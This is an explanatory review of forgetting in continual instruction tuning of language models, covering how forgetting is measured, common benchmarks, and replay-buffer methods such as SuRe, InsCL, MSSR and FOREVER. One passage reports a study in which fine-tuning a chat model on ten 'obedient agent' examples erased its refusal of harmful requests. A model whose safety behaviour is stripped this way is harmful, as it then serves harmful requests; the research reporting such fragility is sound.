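# Replay buffers and parameter isolation against forgetting in continual instruction tuning of language models

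## Continual instruction tuning and how forgetting is measured

Continual instruction tuning means fine-tuning one language model on a sequence of tasks, each phrased as a written instruction, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general language patterns from a large body of text. A company might train its model to sort support tickets in January, summarise meetings in March and complete code in June, then find that the June model sorts tickets worse than the January model did. Researchers call this drop in performance forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

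The two main remedies for forgetting in the literature are replay and parameter isolation. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into each new round of training. Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights, or its own directions in weight space, which later training does not change. Published comparisons of the two are hard to interpret without knowing how each study measures forgetting, which tasks it uses, and whether the model receives a label identifying each input's task.

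Instruction tuning began with training on all tasks together, so there was no earlier task to forget. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on a mixture of more than 60 datasets rewritten as natural-language instructions. The model improved on types of task it had not been trained on, and without any worked examples in the prompt it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Continual instruction tuning keeps the instruction format but trains the model on the tasks one at a time.

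*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced O-LoRA, uses a typical format in which each example has a task definition, a list of permitted answers, the input text and the expected answer. For example, a film review comes with a question about its sentiment and a choice of labels, and the model has to write the right label. Since every task has text as both input and output, one network can handle them all without a separate output layer for each.

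### Why training on a new task damages an old one

The goal is a single set of weights that does well on tasks 1 to T. At stage t, however, the training data come only from task t, and nothing in the procedure checks the others. One gradient step moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers the current loss, L_t. To a first approximation, the same step changes the loss on an earlier task i by

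ΔL_i ≈ −η (∇L_i · ∇L_t)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point broadly the same way, the old task improves along with the new one. If they point in opposite ways, the old loss rises. If they stand at right angles, the old loss stays put, which is the case that O-LoRA and its relatives try to bring about.

The approximation holds only for one small step. An old task's gradient is close to zero at the end of its own training, so the first step on a new task barely raises its loss. The harm grows as the weights move further in directions where the old loss curves upward. But in controlled experiments on synthetic data, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the initial steps on a new task can already disrupt performance on previous ones.

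### LoRA adapters

Many of the studies leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The usual choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for full fine-tuning. A layer that would normally compute Wx from its input x computes instead

h = Wx + ABx

Here W is the original d × k weight matrix, which training does not change. A is d × r and B is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues swap the names and write the product as BA.) One of the two matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, a developer can add AB to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

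For a square matrix of width 4,096, W holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 holds 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two matrices in each attention layer (the part of the network that relates words to one another), which at this width and rank gives 131,072 trainable numbers per layer. Very low ranks can be enough. On a task of writing database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.8% with rank 8, a difference within the noise. Hu and colleagues do not expect such low ranks to work for every task.

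A model can still forget earlier tasks when W is frozen. If the same A and B are trained on each task in turn, every new task overwrites the values learned for the previous one. Wang and colleagues trained a single adapter on 15 tasks in sequence and ended with an average accuracy of 1.6%.

### Scoring a sequence

The standard measures go back to *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), by David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. They start from a grid of scores in which R(t, i) is the test score on task i after training on task t. Take an invented sequence of three tasks:

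| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | | |
| Task 2 | 84 | 70 | |
| Task 3 | 60 | 66 | 75 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (60 + 66 + 75) / 3 = 67. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score at the end of its own training:

BWT = the sum of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over the T − 1 earlier tasks, divided by T − 1

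The score on task 1 fell from 80 to 60 and the score on task 2 from 70 to 66, so backward transfer is (−20 − 4) / 2 = −12. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means later training helped on earlier tasks.

*Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) divides by the total number of tasks rather than the number of earlier ones, so it includes the last task, which has had no chance to change. The same model then scores −8. The benchmark paper *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also gives a formula that divides by all tasks, but its reported figures divide by the number of earlier tasks. For the chat model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the losses on seven earlier tasks add up to 57.8 points. The paper reports −8.3, which is a seventh of that, whereas an eighth would be −7.2. A paper's formula therefore may not match its reported numbers. The sign can vary too,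 since the same run appears as −8.3% in one of the paper's tables and 8.3% in another. The choice of divisor matters less for longer sequences, because dividing by all tasks shrinks the figure by a third for three tasks but by only a fifteenth for fifteen.

The forgetting rate is closely related to backward transfer, and *SAPT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both. It is each earlier task's best score at any previous stage minus its final score, averaged over those tasks. In the example, training on task 2 raised task 1's score from 80 to 84, so the forgetting rate is (24 + 4) / 2 = 14, while backward transfer is −12. When both measures use the same divisor, the forgetting rate is never smaller than the loss measured by backward transfer.

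Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, and its definitions differ in substance. Zhao and colleagues compare a task's score at the end of its own training with the score of a model trained on that task alone. If separate models reached 80, 72 and 71 in the example, the differences would be 0, −2 and +4, and forward transfer, their average, would be about +0.7. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* uses the term for the effect on tasks that the model has not trained on yet. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

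"Average accuracy" can mean the average across tasks after the final training stage, or the mean of such averages over all stages. *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, a survey by Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses the second meaning. In its example, accuracy averages 80 after the first task, 77 after the second and 67 after the third, so "Average Accuracy" is 74.7. The survey calls the final average of 67 "Last".

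None of these numbers is enough on its own, because a model that has learned little can't forget much. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a method that picks from a pool of trained prompts had a backward transfer of −7.95, half the loss of plain replay, but its average performance was 12.73, compared with 35.37 for replay.

A model's score on a task can drop even if the model has kept the relevant knowledge. One task in TRACE, FOMC, asks whether a statement about monetary policy is hawkish or dovish. Vicuna-13B scored 74.1% on it after learning it and 73.1% two tasks later. Its score fell to zero after training on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, then returned to 75.4% after the next task, arithmetic, with no FOMC examples in between. Guessing among the labels would have scored above zero, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form but could still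 classify the statements.

Zheng and colleagues argue that many drops in performance reflect lost "task alignment" rather than lost knowledge, and they call this spurious forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that measuring accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or is only hidden. A different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, sometimes brings the skill back. Replaying a few old examples may therefore restore little more than the model's habit of answering the old task.

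### The four test beds

Most of the evidence on text models comes from four task sequences.

| Test bed | Tasks | Training examples | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short classification benchmark | 5 with BERT, 4 with T5 | 115,000 per task (BERT); 16 per task (T5, few-shot version) | accuracy |
| 15-task sequence | 15 | 1,000 per task in later work | mainly accuracy |
| SuperNI sequence | 15 | 1,000 per task | Rouge-L or accuracy |
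| TRACE | 8 | 5,000 per task | accuracy and three text-similarity scores |

The short benchmark has a four-dataset version and a five-dataset version, and papers give both counts. The five datasets are AG News, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers, all of them sentiment or topic classification. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used all five with BERT, an older model that classifies text through an added output layer. With T5, which generates its answers as text, it followed an earlier protocol that leaves out Yelp. The O-LoRA paper mentions five datasets, but its task orders list four. Leaving out Yelp matters because Amazon and Yelp are the same five-way sentiment task on different reviews, so they are the pair where training on one is most likely to help with the other.

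Razdaibiedina and colleagues also built the 15-task sequence. It adds four datasets from GLUE and five from SuperGLUE (two collections of language-understanding tests), plus the IMDB film reviews, to the five datasets. Their training sets had 20, 200 or 1,000 examples per class. Later papers, including O-LoRA and SAPT, use 1,000 examples per task. For DBpedia, which has 14 classes, this means training on 1,000 examples instead of the 14,000 used at 1,000 per class.

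Zhao and colleagues assembled the SuperNI sequence from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with expert-written instructions. It has three tasks each from dialogue generation, information extraction, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Most tasks are scored with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Each task has only 100 test examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and only differences in the average across tasks deserve much weight.

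TRACE was created in response to criticism that older datasets were too easy and that many were already in the instruction-tuning data of current models, which may therefore have been trained on the "new" tasks. Its eight tasks cover Chinese stance detection, monetary policy, meeting summaries, Python completion, science questions, two kinds of arithmetic problem and simplified German news, with 2,000 test examples each. An average over TRACE combines accuracy with similarity scores for summaries, code and simplified text, so a one-point difference means different things on different tasks. The benchmark also measures loss of abilities outside the task sequence, which backward transfer does not. For example, sequential training reduced the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to about 2%.

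### Who knows which task it is

Task identity is the label that identifies which task an example belongs to. In the easiest setting, the label is available during both training and testing. Razdaibiedina and colleagues assume this for Progressive Prompts, which trains a short string of artificial input tokens for each task. In a harder setting, the label is available only during training. O-LoRA and SAPT work this way, and Guo and colleagues include this condition in their definition of continual learning for generative models. In the hardest setting, labels are missing in training too, and the stream of examples has no marked task boundaries. The O-LoRA and SAPT papers both leave this setting to future work.

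An instruction usually identifies the type of task, but it may not identify the dataset. In the O-LoRA prompts, for example, the four sentiment datasets share the same question.

The difference between the settings can be enormous. Zhao and colleagues reran Progressive Prompts without labels at test time, and it averaged 7.98 on the 15-task sequence. The original paper's averages were 79.5 with 1,000 examples per class and 76.2 with 20, so the amount of data hardly explains the gap. Differences in implementation may explain some of it, but a score obtained with labels is clearly a poor guide to performance without them.

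### Two reference points

Papers usually compare a continual method with two alternatives that avoid forgetting. The first is multi-task training, which trains one model on the data of all tasks at once. The second trains a separate model for each task, but then training on one task can't improve performance on another, and someone has to pick the right model at test time.

Other approaches can outperform multi-task training, although Wang and colleagues call it "the upper bound of continual learning" and Zhao and colleagues note that this is the common view. In the O-LoRA paper's results on the 15-task sequence, separate models score 78.1 and multi-task training scores 76.5. Zhao and colleagues report that SAPT, a continual method, also beats multi-task training.

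Joint training pools data across related tasks, which helps most when each task has little data, but it also forces one set of weights to compromise between tasks. The T5 results of Razdaibiedina and colleagues fit that account. Multi-task training scores higher than separate training at 20 examples per class (70.7 against 68.2), but lower at 200 (72.5 against 73.7) and 1,000 (76.3 against 78.1). With BERT, however, multi-task training scores higher at all three sizes. On TRACE, with only 500 examples per task, separate models score 57.6 against 52.3 for joint training, so scarce data do not guarantee an advantage for joint training. Training details may explain some of these differences, because memory limits forced Razdaibiedina and colleagues to use a batch size of 2 for multi-task training, against 8 elsewhere.

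Papers also reuse each other's reference figures. On the short benchmark, the O-LoRA paper lists 80.0 for multi-task training and 70.0 for separate models. This gap may largely reflect a difference in data rather than a benefit from joint training, because 70.0 is exactly what Razdaibiedina and colleagues obtained for separate models with 16 training examples per task. The same O-LoRA table lists 78.0, 77.7 and 77.9 for Progressive Prompts on three orders of the 15-task sequence, but these match, order by order, the Progressive Prompts paper's scores for BERT on five datasets.

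## How a replay buffer works

Replay changes what the model trains on and leaves its architecture alone. At stage i, the training set is the new task's data plus a fraction r of each earlier dataset:

training set at stage i = D_i + r·D_1 + r·D_2 + … + r·D_(i−1)

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, used this formula to teach eight text-generation tasks to T0, a model that already had instruction tuning on 50 datasets. With r = 0 the earlier datasets drop out, which leaves plain sequential training. With r = 1 the model trains on everything seen so far, so each stage is multi-task training with one more dataset than the last. (The final weights may still differ from those of an ordinary multi-task model, because each stage starts from a model that has already trained on the earlier tasks.)

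A small buffer size r can still mean a lot of replay, because r applies to every earlier dataset. Scialom and colleagues set each of T0's 50 datasets to 100,000 examples, so r = 1% means 1,000 examples per dataset and 50,000 in total. If the new task has 100,000 examples, the replay ratio is one old example for every two new ones.

### One training stage

Suppose the model has learned tasks 1 to t − 1 and must now learn task t. The batch sizes below are the ones Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) used in *SuRe* to train LoRA adapters on T5.

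1. Load the weights from the previous stage and the buffer, which holds complete examples (instruction, input and answer) from tasks 1 to t − 1.
2. At each training step, draw 64 examples from the new task.
3. On every k-th step, also draw 32 examples from the buffer and add them to the batch.
4. Compute the loss on the whole batch and update the weights.
5. At the end of the stage, pick some examples of task t to store, remove older ones to make room, and discard the rest of task t's data.

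Old and new examples have the same loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, use the standard one for instruction tuning:

L = −(1/|y|) Σ log p(y_j | x, y_1 … y_(j−1))

Here x is the instruction and input, and y is the answer, so the model trains on producing the answer, not on predicting the instruction. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) write the combined objective as L_new + λ·L_buffer, where λ sets how much the old examples count. A plain average over 64 new and 32 old examples corresponds to λ = 1/2. If replay happens only on every second step, as in the SuRe paper's listed settings, these batch sizes give one old example for every four new ones. However, the paper describes its main runs as 1:2.

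### Which examples stay in the buffer

A buffer with room for M examples soon fills up, and reservoir sampling is the usual way to decide which examples to keep. This algorithm from the 1980s draws a uniform random sample from a stream of unknown length. It stores the first M examples. After that, it stores the n-th example with probability M/n, replacing a stored example picked at random.

This gives every example the same chance. Before the n-th arrival, each earlier example was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). The newcomer pushes out any particular stored example with probability M/n × 1/M = 1/n. Each earlier example is therefore still there with probability

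M/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = M/n

When every example has an equal chance of being stored, larger tasks take up more of the buffer. If one task has 9,000 examples and another has 1,000, a buffer of 300 will hold about 270 from the larger task and 30 from the smaller. A third task with only 100 examples would get about three places, and could by chance get none.

If the developer knows where one task ends and the next begins, the buffer can give each task an equal quota of slots. SuRe does this by giving each task S/d of the buffer's S slots after d tasks. With S = 300, each task has 150 slots after two tasks and 20 after fifteen. Hazard and colleagues compared quotas with a reservoir on the 15-task sequence, choosing examples at random in both. At a replay ratio of 1:4, quotas scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher, depending on the buffer size. At 1:8, with a buffer of 300, the reservoir scored 1.2 points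 higher.

Hazard and colleagues think class imbalance probably explains the reservoir's weaker results. Dataset size can't be the main cause, because each task in their sequence supplied 1,000 training examples. Another possible cause is that the reservoir takes in examples of the current task during training, so some of the replay goes to a task the model is already learning. The quota version adds them only at the end of training on that task.

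### Why a few examples can protect a whole task

Twenty examples seem too few to preserve a task that had 1,000. One explanation is that the buffer stands in for the old training set. Replay adds a second term to the earlier formula for the effect of one small step on an old task's loss:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new + λ ∇L_old · g)

where g is the gradient on the replayed examples. If g equals ∇L_old, the last term becomes −ηλ|∇L_old|², which can only lower the old loss. This term is close to zero when the new stage begins and grows as the old task gets worse, so it works like a spring. The match doesn't have to be exact, since replay helps whenever g and ∇L_old point broadly the same way. The sampling error in g also depends on how many examples are in the sample, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset they came from. A thousand random examples represent a dataset of a million about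 as well as one of 100,000.

The weakness in this argument is that the model sees the same stored examples repeatedly. Once it has memorised them, their gradient vanishes, even if performance on the rest of the task is getting worse. *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) lists overfitting to a small buffer among the main criticisms of replay.

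The other explanation is spurious forgetting, in which the model still has a skill but the old instruction no longer triggers it. A few examples may then be enough for the instruction to trigger the skill again.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with invented biographies, so that they knew which facts the model had learned and when. They trained the model on 100,000 fictional people, then on questions about them, and then on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught it the answers in the test half, yet it scored 96% even when the retraining came after the entire new task.

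That is strong evidence that the model retained the facts, but half of the old data is far more than a small buffer holds. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to replay. Training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent cut its safety score, the share of harmful requests to which it gives no harmful answer, from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. However, refusing is a single behaviour, so it is probably easier to restore than a task with many different answers.

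In *Reviving Dormant Memories*, Sun and Gao (2024) recovered old skills without retraining. They took models that had finished the 15-task sequence and added the start of a correct rationale, or line of reasoning, to the prompt. Mistral-7B returned to its earlier level on CB, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, when given the first 20% of the rationale. It needed 40% on MNLI, a larger test of the same kind. Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model, needed 60%. That much of the rationale may reveal a lot about the answer, even though Sun and Gao tried to keep the answer out of the part they supplied.

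In their other, cleaner test, Sun and Gao put worked examples from unrelated tasks in front of the old instruction, which prompted the model to write its own rationale. This recovered only some of the lost performance, even though they searched for the best set of examples for each task.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked inside the network for the old skills. A function vector is a numerical summary of a task, taken from the model's activity while it reads a prompt with worked examples. To build one, they found the ten attention heads (units within the attention layers) that contribute most to correct answers, averaged each head's output over many prompts, and added up the ten averages.

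When Jiang and colleagues added the original model's vector for HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a passage, to the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, its score rose by 7.3 points on average at the best of the five layers they tried. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned also helped. In one run, this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, about half of the way back to the original 57.9. Adding the old vector should have done little if fine-tuning had overwritten the skill. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new training changes which functions an input activates and leaves the old functions in place, although the recovery was only partial.

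*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the link between an instruction and the right behaviour depends mostly on the first few tokens of the output. On this view, fine-tuning only the output layers can restore performance on an old task.

Scialom and colleagues also tested T0 on 12 datasets that were in neither its training data nor the replay buffer. Without replay, the model's performance on them collapsed as it learned a new task. When they replayed 0.25% of T0's own training data, performance was almost stable. Replay must therefore have preserved something more general than the replayed tasks, such as the ability to follow an instruction. This doesn't rule out the gradient explanation, because tasks that rely on the same ability may also have similar gradients.

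*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests how both explanations could be right. In its experiments, a model learned two sets of facts, A and B, and then trained only on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on A, and then slowly declined. In a simplified model of memory, the new facts push every old representation h in the same direction at first:

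rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

where α measures how much structure the facts share. This common shift hides the old facts but hardly changes their positions relative to one another. Each fact also drifts in its own way, and that slower damage lasts. In a small transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

If forgetting in instruction tuning has the same two parts, a handful of old examples should be enough to correct the common shift, because nearly any old example shows its direction. They would do much less for individual facts that are not in the buffer. This is an inference, since the study did not use replay. It would explain why small buffers do well on classification benchmarks, where accuracy depends mostly on answering the right question with the allowed labels.

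### Keeping the most surprising examples

Random selection treats all examples as equally worth keeping. SuRe keeps the ones that the model predicts worst. The score for an example z with T tokens is its average negative log-probability:

s(z) = −(1/T) Σ log p(z_t | z_1 … z_(t−1))

SuRe scores all of a task's examples and fills the task's quota with the highest-scoring ones. An example scores 0.69 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05.

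Hazard and colleagues argue that surprising examples have large gradients, so a buffer of them should capture more of the old task's gradient than a random one. They compare this to importance sampling, which draws influential cases more often and then gives them less weight to keep the average unbiased. SuRe doesn't do this reweighting, so its buffer is a skewed sample of the old task. They offer no general proof that surprise brings the buffer closer to the old data, and they cite two earlier studies in which this kind of selection did poorly.

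The theory behind SuRe divides forgetting into separate sources of error:

expected forgetting ≤ A·D(P, q) + B·σ²/(μN) + C·Δ

The selection error, D(P, q), measures how far the buffer's distribution q is from P, the distribution of all the old data. The next term is the integration error, which comes from the noise σ² of training on small batches. N is the number of steps, and μ is a constant that describes the shape of the loss. Δ reflects how far apart the best weights for different tasks are. Choosing better examples reduces only the selection error.

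To reduce the integration error, SuRe uses two LoRA adapters. The fast adapter trains on new and replayed examples in the normal way. The slow adapter doesn't train on examples at all, but moves a little towards the fast one after each step:

θ_slow ← β·θ_slow + (1 − β)·θ_fast

With β = 0.995, the slow adapter is roughly an average over the last 200 steps, so brief swings in the weights largely cancel out. Only the slow adapter is active when the finished model answers questions.

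As written, the paper's bound doesn't support this design. It sets B = 1/(1 − β), which grows as the averaging gets stronger, but the text says that stronger averaging reduces the error. The experiments are better evidence. Accuracy on the 15-task sequence changed by less than a point between β = 0.985 and β = 0.995, then fell by 16 to 18 points at 0.999, probably because training was too short for such a slow average. Fifteen tasks of 1,000 examples each take about 235 steps at 64 examples per step, and at β = 0.999 the untrained starting value would still have 79% of the weight in the slow adapter's average.

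In the main results, SuRe without the slow adapter scores 72.1 on the 15-task sequence and reservoir replay scores 69.1, but only SuRe has quotas in that comparison. When random selection has the same quotas and timing, selecting by surprise instead changes accuracy by −0.2 to +1.7 points across the buffer sizes and replay ratios that Hazard and colleagues tried. Adding the slow adapter to random selection gains 0.9 to 1.9 points over the same range, so averaging the weights helps at least as much as choosing the examples, and the two work well together. With 300 stored examples and a ratio of 1:2, random selection scores 73.4, surprise 74.2, random selection with the slow adapter 74.8, and the full method 76.1.

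One variant of SuRe scored only how surprising the label was, because the label is what the model has to get right. Its accuracy was well below even that of reservoir replay, at 64.9% against 76.9% on the short benchmark and 61.2% against 69.1% on the 15-task sequence. Hazard and colleagues think that examples with the most surprising labels filled the buffer, while other classes may never have got in. Scoring the full sequence avoids this partly because, when the answer is one or two words long, the score mostly measures how unusual the input text is.

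The best time to add examples is less clear. On the 15-task sequence, adding them after training on a task scored about a point higher than adding them before, but on the short benchmark it scored about one to two points lower.

### Dividing replay between tasks

InsCL varies how much replay each old task gets. Tasks that differ most from the current one get the most, on the theory that training on a similar task already helps to preserve the old one. Wang and colleagues measure the difference between two tasks by the Wasserstein distance between their instructions, which is the least total cost of moving one set of points onto another. Each point here is a numerical representation of an instruction. Old task j then gets

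α_j = α × W_j / (sum of W over all old tasks)

where W_j is its distance from the current task and α is the total number of replayed examples. With a total of 600 and distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the three old tasks would get 60, 180 and 360 examples.

Within each task, InsCL favours examples with detailed and unusual instructions. It uses GPT-4 to tag each instruction with its requirements, then scores the instruction by summing log(N/f) over its tags, where N is the number of instructions so far and f is how often the tag occurs. A tag found in 10 of 1,000 instructions adds 4.6, while one found in half of them adds 0.7.

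To test InsCL, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA-7B on 16 groups of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. They scored each old task as a percentage of the score of a model trained on that task alone. With the same number of replayed examples, InsCL beat random replay by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 points in three task orders. Some other selection rules did much worse than random replay. Keeping the examples closest to the centre of each cluster in the data scored about 10 points lower in one order, apparently because many of those examples were near-duplicates.

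Sun and Gao tested InsCL's rule for dividing replay among tasks by itself, choosing the examples within each task at random. On four models, it beat equal shares by 0.2 to 2.3 points. They also proposed their own rule, based on their finding that old instructions stop producing the right reasoning. It compares how well the model predicts a correct rationale with and without the instruction, and gives more replay to tasks where the instruction helps least. This rule beat equal shares by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and beat InsCL's rule on three of the four models, but by less than a point.

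These comparisons fix the number of replayed examples but not the computing time. SuRe, for instance, needs an extra pass through each new dataset to score it. Bai and colleagues allow unlimited storage and fix the computing budget instead. They cite earlier work in which no continual learning method tested beat random replay under a limited computing budget.

Bai and colleagues' method, mix-cd, replays more of the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which they call collateral damage. Checking every old example would take too much computation, so mix-cd sorts them into groups, such as by language or by the old model's loss. It counts the damaged examples among those already replayed from each group and draws more from the worst-affected groups. Training already makes the predictions needed for these counts. Bai and colleagues report a better trade-off between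 old and new tasks than random replay gives with the same amount of computation.

### Deciding when to replay

MSSR and FOREVER both borrow from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which shows that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Both methods replay often at the start of a new task and leave longer gaps later. In the biographies experiment, most of the damage came in the first 150 steps, so there is a reason for this schedule that doesn't depend on how human memory works.

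MSSR keeps an estimate of how well the model remembers each stored example. This memory strength m starts at 1 and decays with each step:

m ← m × exp(−h), with h = (a + γ·φ(loss)) / S

Here a is the base decay rate, φ converts the example's loss to a standard scale, γ sets how much the loss matters, and S is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets m to 1 and normally raises S, which slows the next decay. Weaker examples are more likely to be selected, and the share of old examples in each batch falls over time.

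Lu and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. MSSR's average score was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than that of replay at fixed intervals. Fixed replay itself gained only 0.5 to 0.7 points over no replay, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Both methods used the same number of training steps, but they may not have replayed the same number of examples, because MSSR changes the share of replayed examples during training. It is also uncertain how much the spacing contributes, because the paper contains two versions of the relevant test, and the gain over fixed intervals is 4.5 points in one and 2.4 in the other.

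*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) schedules replay by how much the model has changed rather than by the number of training steps, because a model may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. It measures this change by adding up the size of every update to the trainable weights. The total over the first 24 steps of a task counts as one "day", and replay takes place on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on. On the SuperNI sequence, this scored 1.2 points higher than the same schedule counted in steps.

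Feng and colleagues also compared schedules with the same amount of replay, using one task order and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Schedules with widening gaps between replays scored 42.5, those with even gaps 40.9 and those with narrowing gaps 37.2. Doubling the gap each time scored 42.3, so the exact human-derived intervals matter little.

FOREVER's gain of 1.6 points over even gaps is much smaller than its advantage over ordinary fixed-interval replay across all SuperNI task orders, where the full method scores 42.1 and fixed-interval replay scores 34.7. But FOREVER also penalises moving the weights away from their values at the end of the previous task, and the penalty is stronger when the weights are changing fast. Removing the penalty lowers its score in the single-order test from 42.5 to 39.9, a larger loss than the 1.6 points from switching to even gaps.

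## How much replay is enough

For a short sequence of fine-tuning tasks, replaying 1% of each old dataset removes most of the forgetting. This has become a rule of thumb, but papers use "1%" for several different quantities, and the amount of old data it refers to can differ by a factor of fifty.

### What "1% replay" can mean

A percentage can describe how many old examples the developer stores, or how many the model trains on for each new example. It can also apply to every old task separately or to the training stage as a whole. Take eight tasks of 5,000 examples each, as in TRACE. For one pass through the eighth task, "1%" could mean any of the following:

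| Meaning of "1%" | Old examples stored | Old examples replayed | Old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of each old task, replayed once | 350 | 350 | 1:14 |
| 1% of the new task's size, shared among the old tasks | 50 | 50 | 1:100 |
| 1% of each batch, drawn from all the old data | 35,000 | 50 | 1:99 |
| 1% of each old task, replayed at a ratio of 1:2 | 350 | 2,500 | 1:2 |

The definitions also differ more as the number of tasks grows. If the buffer holds 1% of each old task, it always contains 50 examples from the first task. If all old tasks share 50 places, the first task fills all of them while the model learns the second task, but only about seven while it learns the eighth.

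*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the size of the replay buffer in more than one way. For ordinary replay, it describes the buffer as a percentage of each old task. For its own method, which replays answers that the model itself wrote, the buffer is a percentage of one task's size, shared among all the old tasks. At 1%, ordinary replay would use 350 examples by the eighth task, and the paper's method would use 50. However, the paper's general definition caps any buffer at a percentage of the current task, so the ordinary replay runs may also have used only 50.

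The number of replayed examples also doesn't show how much text is replayed. In TRACE, the average input is 39 tokens long in one arithmetic task and 3,550 in meeting summarization. Fifty examples therefore contain about 2,000 input tokens in the arithmetic task and about 178,000 in meeting summarization.

### Where the 1% rule comes from

The rule comes from experiments in which Scialom and colleagues taught T0 new tasks. They began with one task at a time (writing headlines that contain a given word, simplifying text, or writing haiku) and replayed 0%, 0.25% or 1% of every dataset in T0's original training. On the 12 datasets outside that training, replaying 0.25% was enough to prevent the collapse, and at 1% performance was flat. They tested nothing between 0% and 0.25%, so the minimum could be lower.

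They then trained T0 on eight new tasks in a row with 1% replay, adding 1% of each new task's data to the buffer as they went. After the last task, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 98.0% of its reference performance and the 11-billion-parameter model kept 99.8%.

The paper describes the reference as the score of a model fine-tuned on one task alone. But for all eight tasks, the reference scores are identical to those of the sequential model just after it learned each task. The percentages therefore measure how much the model kept, not whether it learned each task as well as a separate model would have. They are also averages, so gains offset losses. In the smaller model, the main headline score fell by 6% relative to its reference, while one of the simplification scores rose by almost as much.

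By the last task, the training set included 1,000 examples from each of T0's 50 datasets and each of the seven new tasks learned earlier, so old data made up 36% of it.

For small datasets, the buffer held far more than 1% of the distinct examples, because Scialom and colleagues repeated the data until each dataset reached 100,000 examples. The haiku training set had 9,742 poems, so its 1,000 places in the buffer could hold about a tenth of them. The COVID-19 dataset had only 2,019 question–answer pairs, so its 1,000 places could hold 40–50% of them. The COVID-19 task required the model to memorize answers, and a small sample should help least with memorization.

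A control experiment suggests that the eight new tasks needed much less replay than this. Scialom and colleagues ran the same sequence on T5, the model from which T0 was made. T5 had not been trained on the T0 datasets, so the replayed examples presumably came only from the new tasks, and there were at most 7,000 of them alongside 100,000 new examples. The 3-billion-parameter T5 still ended with scores similar to T0's. Even a far smaller T5 kept most of what it had learned, although its COVID-19 score fell from 54.1 to 49.5. A 3-billion-parameter model with random starting weights could not learn the tasks properly. Scialom and colleagues conclude that pre-training, rather than size or instruction tuning, makes such light replay possible.

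### From 1% to 10% on TRACE

Chen and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary replay while fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TRACE:

| Replay | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.02 | −13.93 | |
| 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 | 69% |
| 2% | 63.68 | −3.89 | 72% |
| 5% | 64.50 | −3.53 | 75% |
| 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 | 90% |

Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from the first 1% of replay. Raising replay from 1% to 5% improves backward transfer by less than a point, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds about two more points. In two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, 1% replay also removed about 69% of the forgetting.

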